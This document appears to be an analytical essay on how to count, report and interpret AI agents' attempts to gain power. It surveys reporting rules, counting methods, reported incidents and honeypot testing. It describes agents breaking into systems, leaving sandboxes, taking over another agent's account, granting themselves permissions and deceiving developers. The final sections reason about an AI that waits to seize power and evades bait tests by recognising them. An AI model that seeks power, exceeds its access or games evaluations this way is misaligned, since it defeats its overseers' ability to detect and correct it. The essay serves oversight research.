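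The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has definitions of AI incidents and hazards that governments can adopt. An incident must have caused harm of a kind on a list much like the EU's. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Failed attempts count as hazards, but so does a badly configured server that no agent has touched. Anyone who wants to know how often agents make such attempts would have to separate them from the other hazards.

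The AI Incident Database is a public register that volunteers and researchers fill from outside reports. Its editors accept alleged harm and "near harm", so a blocked attempt can qualify, but only if somebody has made it public. Most attempts inside a laboratory never reach it. The design of a report form can also affect which incidents get counted. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a sample form with a starred field for who or what the incident affected. A developer reporting a blocked attempt would have little to write there.

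### Four cases under seven sets of rules

Suppose a frontier model is doing routine work inside the company that developed it. Nobody is testing it, and nobody has told it to do any of the following.

- In the blocked attempt, it sends a command to create an administrator account in a former employee's name, and the server rejects it. It has got past no other control.
- In the reconnaissance case, it looks through settings that it has permission to read, finds a folder that somebody left open by mistake, and goes no further.
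- In the abandoned plan, it writes in its reasoning that it will take an administrator's key, then drops the idea.
- In the success without harm, it creates the account but never uses it, and the company deletes it the next day.

| Rules | Blocked attempt | Reconnaissance only | Abandoned plan | Success without harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, October 2026 | Near-miss; arguably a control incident | Near-miss if the risk was foreseeable | Unclear | Control incident |
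| California SB 53 | Unclear; fourth category only | No | No | Fourth category only, if it shows catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Probably as California | Probably no | Probably no | Probably as California |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | No | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Near miss; may prompt a review | Unclear | Unclear | Near miss; reportable if a serious cybersecurity breach |
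| OECD | Hazard | Hazard if harm was plausible | Unclear | Hazard |
| AI Incident Database | Possible if public | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible if public |

The account in a former employee's name could fall under the fourth category in California's SB 53 because the false name deceives the developer. If the model had used its own name, even the successful case probably wouldn't count under that law. Whether the account shows a catastrophic risk depends on what it controls. An account on a server that stores holiday photographs doesn't show one, but an account that could switch off the monitoring of every agent in the company might.

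The abandoned plan is the hardest case to classify, because a written thought may not be an "occurrence" at all. The agent's reason for stopping helps settle the question. If it put the plan off until the security team went home, the risk is still imminent and the event fits the American definition of a near-miss. If it merely listed the key among its options and chose another, there was hardly an event to record.

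Only the American guidance clearly treats a power grab that succeeds without causing harm as an incident in its own right. This is a serious gap in the others, since people who worry about power-seeking most want to hear about an AI that quietly gains access and does no damage with it.

### Compulsory or voluntary reports of near misses

Under the October guidance, developers first meet any legal duties and then voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. This roughly matches the pattern Wei and Heim found across nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare: governments usually compel reports of severe harm and leave near misses to voluntary schemes. National Law Review adds that reports under the guidance should focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not only on which systems it compromised.

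Near misses are valuable because they are common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. A register limited to major harm would have left out more than 99 percent of the incidents the hospital could learn from. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also points out that adverse event reports can reveal new risks without regulators specifying them in advance.

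The argument for mandatory reporting is that companies often stay silent if they can. Wei and Heim describe American laws that didn't require companies to report data breaches if the data was encrypted. Companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent. AI developers also compete fiercely, and each has reason to hope that another will publish the embarrassing examples.

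In the best-known voluntary scheme, pilots and others report aviation safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. But when the railway regulator copied the scheme, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

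Wei and Heim doubt that aviation is a good model for AI, partly because its schemes grew out of close cooperation with industry and unions. Frontier AI does have one advantage over the railways, since only a few companies need to join. But with so few companies, a single refusal would leave a large gap in the record.

### Penalties and the willingness to look

The strongest objection to compulsory reporting is that it can discourage developers from looking for attempts. Suppose a thorough search of a year's transcripts costs a developer $200,000 and finds 10 blocked attempts, and that fixing the weakness behind each one saves the developer $50,000. The developer comes out $300,000 ahead. If it must also report each attempt, and each report costs it an average of $40,000 in lawsuits, penalties and bad publicity, the reports cost $400,000 in total and the developer loses $100,000. A developer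 that cared only about money would stop searching once the average cost of a report passed $30,000, and the register would receive no reports instead of ten.

SB 53 limits the incentive to hide incidents. It penalises large developers up to 1 million dollars per violation for failing to report a critical safety incident, but not for having one, and it exempts reports from public records requests. However, the 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer can avoid reporting by not looking. The act partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and follow their procedures for identifying critical safety incidents.

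Voluntary reports have drawbacks too. National Law Review expects the new federal definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, and advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate, so that legal privilege protects the results. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear a court will see them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting duties. For example, an engineer who describes a near miss to a rival laboratory might also create evidence of the day the company discovered it.

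Evidence from other fields supports the companies' argument, though they have an interest in making it. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't demand the reports. Wei and Heim also found that reporting schemes rarely both help an industry learn and hold it accountable, because the two aims call for opposite designs.

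It would be better to handle successful breaches and blocked attempts separately. Developers should have to report whenever an agent, without instructions, gets past a security control and gains access, whether or not harm follows. These events are serious enough to justify the burden of reporting, and it is easier to show that an agent broke a control than to show what its aim was. Reports of blocked attempts and reconnaissance should go to a body that can't punish anyone, and the law should bar regulators from using those reports against the companies that send them. A duty to monitor, like the one OpenAI proposed, would address developers' incentive not to look for incidents, especially if outside auditors checked that the monitoring worked.

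Even then, if regulators or newspapers rank developers by how many near misses they report, the developers who report most candidly will look the most dangerous, and a promise not to fine them won't help much.

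## Counting attempts without misleading the reader

The number of attempts a developer reports depends on how it searched and counted as well as on how its agents behaved. Anyone who publishes a count of attempted power grabs should therefore fix five things before counting and print them beside the result:

1. Stage: how far an agent had to get before its conduct counted.
2. Unit: single actions, runs, agents or whole events.
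3. Denominator: how many runs could have produced an attempt.
4. Search method: who or what looked for attempts, in which records, and what they were likely to miss.
5. Duplicates: when two reports or two actions belong to the same attempt.

Counting an attempt from the first unauthorised act meant to gain power fixes when it begins, but news reports seldom follow any such rule. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agent never ran them. Writing the scripts was a preparatory step at most, yet it would count as one entry in a list of incidents, the same as the break-in at Hugging Face.

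The choice of unit can change a total even more. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the research model in one of the Claude break-ins scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it got into a company's system. A reviewer could count this as one event, one run or roughly 9,000 probes. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* is a single entry in a public monitor but covers more than 300 incidents from July 2026.

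In tests, the run is usually the best unit to count, because each run is a separate chance to misbehave and the tester knows how many there were. Outside tests, nobody knows the number of runs, so counting events is more practical. Counts of single actions mainly show how persistent an agent was. When many agents act together, as at Hugging Face, it is better to give both the number of events (one) and the number of agents (about 700).

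The denominator of an attempt rate should include only runs in which an attempt was possible. Suppose agents try to take a credential in 20 of 1,000 runs, but only 100 of the runs contain a credential. The rate is 2 percent overall and 20 percent in the runs with a credential. Adding 1,000 runs without a credential would halve the overall rate, even if the agents' behavior stayed the same.

### How political scientists count coups

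Researchers who study coups have dealt with most of these choices for decades. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010*, count illegal and overt attempts by the military or other members of the state elite to remove a country's leader. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who detained Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 gave up after three days, so their coup failed by that rule.

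Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. Someone who counted only successes would leave out just over half of the cases and could no longer work out how often coups succeed.

Seven days would be a poor threshold for AI. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published was online for only about an hour, but outside systems still installed it. A register could instead record how long an agent kept its access and let readers apply their own threshold.

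Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, but other researchers include them. In *African Military Coups d'État, 1956–2001*, McGowan (2003) found 80 successful coups, 108 failed attempts and 139 reported plots in sub-Saharan Africa. The success rate is 43 percent without the plots and 24 percent with them. The number of plots is almost certainly too low, since people must discuss many more coups than they launch.

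A successful coup is hard to overlook. A failed attempt usually leads to gunfire or arrests, though a government may play it down. A plot comes to light only if somebody betrays it or the government announces it, and governments sometimes invent plots as an excuse to arrest their rivals. Records of earlier stages therefore omit more real cases and include more false ones.

Incomplete records can also create false trends. Suppose that in each of two years AI agents gain power 10 times, try and fail 40 times, and drop 400 plans. In the first year investigators find all of the successes, 80 percent of the failures and 10 percent of the dropped plans, which makes 82 cases. In the second year better monitoring lets them find 20 percent of the dropped plans, and the total rises by almost half, to 122, even though the agents behaved exactly as before. With separate totals for each stage, a reader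 would see that the whole rise came from dropped plans.

### Incidents that users post on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has tried to count misconduct by AI systems in ordinary use. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts with screenshots or shared chats that showed an AI system scheming or engaging in related conduct, such as misaligned behaviour that it didn't hide. They list power-seeking as one type and define it as "attempting to acquire excessive or prohibited resources", so failed attempts count too.

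Even so, the agent seems to have at least partly succeeded in five of their six examples of power-seeking. In one, an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent took over another agent's account and kept posting. In another, an agent running on Google's Gemini edited a settings file to give itself permission to change other files. Users probably notice a changed permission more readily than a blocked attempt to change one, so researchers who rely on users will find few blocked attempts, however they define power-seeking.

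The researchers narrowed the posts down in three steps.

| What remained | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms and contained an image or a shared chat | 3,391,950 |
| Reports, after a cheap AI model removed irrelevant posts | 183,420 |
| Credible reports, scoring at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 |

A headline of "183,420 reports of AI scheming" would be badly misleading, because the cheap model had instructions to keep borderline posts, and only about 1 in 205 of those it kept turned out to be credible. The model may also have discarded credible posts. If just 1 in 10,000 of the 3.2 million it discarded described a credible incident, the researchers missed about 320 reports. The 698 incidents cover every type of scheming-related conduct, so the number of attempts to gain power among them must be smaller.

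The cut-off of 5 matters most. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each report from 0 to 9 according to how strong and credible the evidence was. A score of 5 means the report clearly shows behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and an ordinary error is a less plausible explanation, but the evidence is only partial, the behaviour is fairly minor, or the report's credibility is in doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. With a cut-off of 6, the researchers would have reported 182 incidents, about a quarter as many.

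The higher total isn't necessarily wrong, because the scale mixes the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the conduct, and a stricter cut-off therefore removes some minor incidents along with the doubtful ones. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and published a blog post shaming the maintainer after he rejected it. There is no sign that the agent gained any control over the project, so a count based on outcomes would leave out the highest-scoring incident in the study.

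To check the scoring, the researchers had two experts and nine AI models rate 52 posts. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Opus 4.6 and the experts' combined ratings.

These figures are respectable, but they probably make the total look more reliable than it is. The researchers used the same 52 posts to choose the best of nine models and to measure its agreement. They also picked posts ranging from clear examples to irrelevant ones, which are easy to tell apart, whereas the total depends on distinguishing a score of 4 from a 5. If a stricter reader scored one in five of the 516 a point lower, the total would fall by 103.

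Duplicates can distort a count just as much. One story, about an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails, accounted for 112 of the 895 credible reports. The researchers merged posts with similar wording, then posts that mentioned the same product and the same kind of act within 60 days. This wrongly combined six separate cases in which Claude had deleted different people's data, and the researchers had to split them by hand. They also counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, though by their own descriptions one was a round-up of several agents' mistakes and two were later reports of events already on the list. The error is small compared with the total of 698 incidents, but a written rule that later reports of a listed event never count as new incidents would have prevented it.

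### Whether the number of incidents really rose

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month of the study, which began on 12 October 2025, to 319 in the last, which ended on 12 March 2026. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this with reports that passed the first sorting, which rose 1.7-fold, and with posts that mentioned AI and a negative reaction, which rose 1.3-fold. If people had just been posting more about AI misconduct in general, 65 incidents would have become about 111. The rise is also far too large to be due to chance.

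It could still have an ordinary explanation, because the number of incidents reported is a product of three things:

reported incidents = runs × misconduct per run × share of misconduct that users post with good evidence

If people used agents three times as much by the end of the study and posted a 63 percent larger share of incidents, reported incidents would rise about 4.9-fold (3 × 1.63) with no change in how agents behave. If use only doubled and posting habits stayed the same, misconduct per run would have to rise about 2.5-fold to produce the same increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't have the number of runs, and they accept that without it they can't tell whether models became more inclined to scheme.

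Wider use of agents probably explains much of the rise. Developers released OpenClaw and several new coding models during the study, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues name wider use as one possible cause. The comparison with all reports doesn't rule this out, because those also include vague complaints and stories about chatbots. An agent that deletes files leaves a log, and a screenshot of that log is better evidence than a screenshot of a strange conversation. A shift from chatbots to agents would therefore raise the share of posts with good evidence.

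The Centre has since turned the study into an ongoing Loss of Control Observatory. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the Observatory's figures as 158 incidents in June 2026, 306 in July, and 1,664 for the year as of its 28 August report. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) described July's count as nearly double June's.

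The arithmetic is right, but June was a quiet month. Without June and July, there were 1,200 incidents over at most six months, an average of at least 200 a month. July's total is also slightly below the 319 the study found in its last month, if the observatory still counts the same way. A newspaper that compared July with March instead of June might have reported no rise.

Also in July, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and people who have just read about rogue agents may be quicker to post about their own. According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), the observatory warns that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to talk about problems. Eastern Eye adds that software developers posted most of this year's cases, and that the observatory thinks it is undercounting.

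Following a fixed group of users would provide a better test. The observatory could track the same 500 developers, log how many hours their agents worked, and ask every month about misconduct. It could then adjust for increases in use, and publicity would have less effect on who reported.

A total also depends heavily on where people look. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news stories, added 148 entries of all kinds from May through July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July alone.

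### Anthropic's search of its own records

A developer can search records that outsiders never see and knows how many runs there were. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking exercises in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, counting four runs that attacked the same company as one incident. That is about one run in 23,500, or one incident per 47,000 runs.

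These are success rates, since Claude got into real systems in all six runs. An agent that attacked a company and failed would not be counted. The UK AI Security Institute's figure of 10 runs out of 122 (8 percent) includes failed actions. The two figures differ in the stage counted, the opportunities the agents had and the models tested, so we could learn very little about the models by comparing them.

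In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed a set of runs with internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident from January, which nobody found until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Until then, a chart of incidents by month would have shown none for January. A count should therefore include the date the search ended, because later searches can add incidents to earlier months.

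Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic had now found seven runs, one more than after the first search. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower than the first search's. Most of the added transcripts presumably gave Claude no way to reach a real company, so the first search's smaller denominator is more informative.

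Even the wider search didn't produce a count of attempts. Anthropic's wording allows for less serious cases. In October the company disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The tip had no obvious connection with power, but a small unauthorised gain in access could fall below the same threshold. A scan for signs of internet access could also miss an agent that made itself an administrator on an internal server.

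Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence that the search was thorough. A search that misses a quarter of such cases would still find all four about 32 percent of the time (0.75⁴), and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. A model's reasoning can also mislead AI reviewers. When Anthropic tested monitors that read its models' reasoning, it found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's claims that its surroundings were simulated.

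Two independent searches can be used to estimate how many attempts both missed. Suppose a keyword search finds 30 attempts, expert readers find 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The readers found 20 of the 30 attempts the keyword search found, so they probably find about two-thirds of all attempts, and their 40 imply a total of about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so both searches missed about 10. Biologists estimate fish populations similarly. The method works only if the searches tend to miss different kinds of attempts. Two AI models reading the same transcripts probably miss some of the same kinds, which would make the estimate too low.

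Outsiders sometimes find attempts that no developer has reported. In September 2026 Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, described "apparently failed rudimentary hacking attempts" by AI agents on the website of Library and Archives Canada on two days in May and June. The Associated Press reports that Transluce couldn't confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, though they resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents. The Canadian government saw no sign of a breach.

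### Tens of thousands of episodes

On 26 September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had behaved problematically. According to Digital Trends, these included agents trying to get past websites' guardrails, leaving their sandboxes, breaking into websites and setting up message boards for one another. Some occurred during routine internal tests in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour. In others, agents got past safety measures. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes Axios as calling the problem "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known".

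These accounts leave open all five choices that a count depends on. If the figure refers to separate runs outside deliberate tests, it is alarming even against a total of hundreds of millions of transcripts. But it could also come from just a few runs. Three like the research model's, with about 9,000 probes each, would produce about 27,000 episodes if every probe counted. The Axios report is reasonable evidence that the companies are looking into far more cases than they have published, but its figure is too ambiguous to add to another count or use to show a trend.

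### Four headlines from the same 1,000 runs

Suppose a developer gives an agent a routine task 1,000 times, and every run offers a chance to take over a server that the agent has no permission to use. In 200 runs the agent considers a takeover in its written reasoning. In 80 of those it then probes the server's defences, and in 20 of the 80 it tries to get in but never succeeds.

| What the definition counts | Runs | Possible headline |
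|---|---|---|
| Power gained (outcome-based) | 0 | AI agent makes no power grabs in 1,000 tests |
| Attempts (attempt-based) | 20 | AI agent tries to seize server in 2 percent of tests |
| Attempts and preparatory steps | 80 | AI agent moves towards takeover in 8 percent of tests |
| Any run in which the agent considered it | 200 | AI agent contemplates takeover in a fifth of tests |

All four headlines are accurate, but a reader who saw only the first would think the agent had shown restraint, when the server's defences had stopped it 20 times. The last headline alone would probably lead readers to imagine 200 plots, though in 120 of those runs the agent thought about a power grab but did not act.

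The same log can produce other numbers. Adding up the stages gives 300, but this counts the 20 runs with an attempt three times, since they are also among the 80 and the 200. If the agent tried 25 passwords in each attempt, a developer that counted actions would report 500 attacks. To avoid counting any run twice, the developer can count each one only at the furthest stage it reached: 800 with nothing to report, 120 that got no further than a thought, 60 that got no further than probing and 20 with a failed attempt.

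A fair report might read: "In 1,000 runs that each offered a chance to take over a server, the agent tried 20 times and failed every time. In another 60 runs it probed the server's defences and stopped. Two people read every transcript, and each run counts once." The first sentence would still be accurate if a newspaper printed it alone.

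## Reading failed attempts as warning signs

A careful count shows how often agents tried to gain power, but the failures still need interpretation. A failed attempt can be a sign that an AI is disposed to seek power, that it has some of the skills it would need, or that a safeguard is weaker than people thought. A developer can retrain a model with a bad disposition, restrict the tools of a very skilled one, and repair a weak safeguard.

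The GitHub attempt by AISI's agent clearly showed that the agent would deceive a stranger, and that little stood in its way except an alert student and a careful maintainer. It was weaker evidence of skill, because the agent had misunderstood how to reach its target.

Harmless events can also point to faults in training. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suggested the agent might have written the unused email-copying scripts because of training meant to help models resist prompt injection. A developer that recorded only the power its agents gained would have had no reason to look for a cause.

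An abandoned attempt can expose a weakness that a later model exploits. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the sandbox vulnerability behind the attack on Hugging Face wasn't new. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up.

### Why waiting for success gives the latest warning

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic losses of control into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. In the impossible cases, a warning triggered only by a successful power grab would come too late for anyone to act on it.

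Failures usually come before the first success, but how many depends on how good the AI is at gaining power. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average number of failures before the first success is (1 − *p*)/*p*. This average is 19 when *p* is 5 percent and one when *p* is 50 percent. At 90 percent, there is usually no failure to learn from. People who want to learn from failures therefore have to do so while AI systems are still bad at gaining power.

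Waiting until an attempt succeeds is less reckless when people can undo the result. Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure after the attack, according to The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*. Rebuilding was expensive but possible.

Even successful attempts, however, can go unnoticed for a long time. The same article describes an earlier training run at OpenAI in which agents gained internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six. Staff noticed only when the agents crashed a server. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

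### What counts as a warning shot

Writers on AI safety use "warning shot" for an event, short of a final catastrophe, that alerts people to the danger of AI. They disagree about which events qualify. Some define a warning shot by its effect on opinion, for example by whether it changes the minds of more than half of the people who had dismissed the risk. Others require that the event did no harm, because a literal warning shot doesn't hit anyone. Still others have in mind a disaster on the scale of a major terrorist attack, which would count as a warning only because something worse could follow.

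The GitHub attempt is a warning shot under the second definition and clearly not under the third. Under the first, classifying it would require asking sceptics whether it had changed their minds. That definition is useful for studying politics, but an engineer can't use it to decide whether to take an event seriously. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes the sharper complaint that the idea of a warning shot is circular in practice, because people promise to believe in a risk once an event convinces them of it. The obvious remedy is to agree in advance which events would call for which actions.

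People also dispute whether warning shots change decisions. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res, argued that they mostly won't. He pointed out that governments didn't ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, even after the COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Soares considered this an easier problem than AI. Few people profit from gain-of-function research, whereas enormous economic forces favour rapid AI development, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract. He concluded that governments would probably fail to act on AI warning shots too.

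Commenters on *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* replied that COVID is a single example, and that governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, which many states had strong reasons to want. Another objection is that a warning shot can help without changing what any government does, by making it easier for people inside AI companies to get safety measures adopted. Soares's argument is a strong one against hoping for a coordinated ban, but it has little bearing on what companies will do.

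Sceptics' own forecasts seem to support him. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics said that a series of events that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.10 to 0.25 percent. The rise is small because they start so low, but they would still be learning from the disaster, since it would multiply their odds by 2.5. Somebody who started at 10 percent and gave the same evidence the same weight would end at about 22 percent.

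### What followed the incidents of 2026

OpenAI itself called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" for the company and "for the world", according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. The intrusion succeeded, and it prompted most of the year's responses for which a source gives a cause.

The New Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* adds that the company delayed research and moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, was still on hold in late August. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a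 group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* describes a White House summit with AI companies as a reaction to news that AI models can breach other systems' security.

Failed and harmless events have led to much less action. AISI stopped its tests quickly, but before it knew what the agents had achieved. OpenAI also had warnings before July. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* quotes a letter in which state attorneys general cited reports of several "red flags" inside the company, including an agent that had left instructions for later versions. Whatever OpenAI did about these signs didn't prevent the attack. The closest thing to a new rule for events short of a disaster is probably the disclosure system that OpenAI announced in September, along with six more cases of "unexpected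 or concerning" behaviour.

In the introduction to their October 2026 federal guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA refer only to incidents that "might occur" and name none that had occurred, so the guidance doesn't belong on any of these lists.

This comparison supports but doesn't prove the view that people act on successes and neglect failures. The attack on Hugging Face was also larger than the other events, and it had an outside victim with a strong reason to disclose it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems. Companies may also fix the causes of failed attempts without telling anyone.

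The companies' responses support Soares's critics more than Soares, since a pause and a change in research priorities are real decisions. He has more support on governments, because although they investigated, asked for records and held a summit, none of the responses above puts a binding limit on AI development.

### Proof of danger or proof of resilience

People also neglect near misses because they misread them. In a study published in 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and people in the space industry to judge a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Participants read one of three endings. In the first, the mission succeeded. In the second, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the sun happened to be in a position that let the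 craft keep transmitting. In the third, the sun's position was unlucky and the mission failed. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, but participants judged the manager about as favourably after the near miss as after the success, and more harshly after the failure.

In 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin followed this up by studying decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks after a near miss if they thought of it as a disaster that hadn't happened, and more precautions if the description made it look like a disaster that had almost happened. The wording of an incident report can therefore affect what its readers do, even if every version is accurate.

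People have interpreted the summer's incidents in both ways. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI – OpEd* describes the GitHub case as unauthorised activity followed by containment. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, speaking mainly of the Hugging Face attack, told a conference that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. Both descriptions are fair, because they concern different events and the first addresses whether people regained control, while the second addresses whether they had lost it.

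A blocked attempt should usually make people more confident in the defences and more worried about the agent. Suppose a developer expects one attempt in 10,000 runs and thinks its defences stop 90 percent of attempts, so it expects one success in 100,000 runs. It then finds five attempts in 1,000 runs, all blocked. Even if it raises its estimate of the defences to 95 percent, it should now expect one success in 4,000 runs, because attempts occur in about one run in 200. That is 25 times the rate it first expected, although the defences stopped all five attempts.

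Making somebody responsible for the alarming interpretation could counter the bias toward reassuring ones. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, a former head of CISA proposes a council that would ask for "the most dangerous plausible story" behind recent signals and what to do if it were true. Such a council might find danger everywhere, but it would also have to set out the evidence against each scenario and what nobody yet knows.

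### Heinrich's triangle

Safety managers have long hoped to predict disasters by counting small accidents. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. If attempts by AI agents to gain power followed a fixed ratio like this, counting the harmless ones would show how close a serious one was, and preventing the harmless ones would prevent the serious ones in proportion.

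The evidence is against a fixed ratio. In 1969, Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million reported accidents and found ten minor injuries for every serious one, whereas Heinrich had found 29. Small accidents can also be a poor guide to large ones. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so the low injury rate was little evidence that the plant's most dangerous equipment was safe. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found that American airlines with more non-fatal incidents tended to have a lower risk of passenger deaths, perhaps because careful airlines report more incidents.

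Anthropic's Siren test gives the same warning about AI, since reaching outside the sandbox and misusing the bait didn't decline in proportion.

Heinrich's idea survives in part, since small events are informative about large ones when both have the same causes. An agent that harmlessly leaves its sandbox to finish a task has probably taken the same path as one that later does harm, so blocking that path helps against both. But a power grab by an AI that has concealed its aims for a year may involve no such small events.

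### The AI that waits

A capable AI that wanted power would have good reason to wait until it expected to succeed, because a failed attempt could lead its operators to retrain it or shut it down. Visible failures would therefore come mostly from incautious systems. The agents of 2026 fit this description. They acted to finish their tasks, some left their plans in writing, and several acted on bad guesses about where they were.

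Suppose an AI has 100 opportunities to gain power and attempts nothing. How reassuring is that? Consider three systems:

- A reckless system attempts 5 percent of the time. The chance of a clean record is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent.
- A system averse to power grabs attempts 0.1 percent of the time, by mistake. The chance of a clean record is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent.
- A system that is waiting for a better chance also attempts 0.1 percent of the time, and so also has about a 90 percent chance of a clean record.

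The record almost rules out the reckless system, but it doesn't distinguish the averse system from the one that is waiting. Someone who began by thinking the three equally likely should now give the reckless system a probability of about 0.3 percent and each of the others just under 50 percent. The AI's good behaviour has raised the probability that it is waiting from a third to almost a half. More opportunities of the same kind won't distinguish the averse system from the waiting one, because both would respond identically.

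Waiting is risky for the AI too, because developers often replace or retrain their models. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of success now and would have a 50 percent chance in two years if it were still running with the same goals. If it cares only about eventual success, it should act now only if its chance of lasting that long unchanged is below 2 percent (0.01 ÷ 0.5). If its chance of success now were 10 percent, that threshold would be 20 percent. Frequent replacement could therefore lead some models to act early, when they are likely to fail. But a model that expects its successors to share its goals wouldn't need to act early, because it could leave the attempt to them.

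Developers can also make the problem worse by training models not to repeat detected attempts. This training may remove the tendency to seek power or only the carelessness that revealed it, and the record would look equally good in both cases.

### Bait, mistakes and suspicion

The averse system and the waiting one should behave differently when success looks likely, and a honeypot test is meant to create that situation. Suppose the waiting system attempts a power grab 20 percent of the time when it believes an opportunity is real. Its chance of passing 20 convincing tests is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, whereas the averse system passes them all about 98 percent of the time. Twenty such tests would distinguish the two systems far better than 100 ordinary opportunities.

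Evaluation awareness weakens this result, because a system that is waiting has reason to refuse bait it recognises. The model that voiced suspicion most often in Siren did so in 67 percent of scenarios. If the waiting system recognised that share of tests and might take the bait only in the rest, it would pass all 20 about 26 percent of the time. A clean record would then be roughly four times as likely from an averse system as from a waiting one, which is still useful evidence. If the waiting system recognised 95 percent of tests, it would pass all 20 about 82 percent of the time, and the tests would hardly distinguish the two systems.

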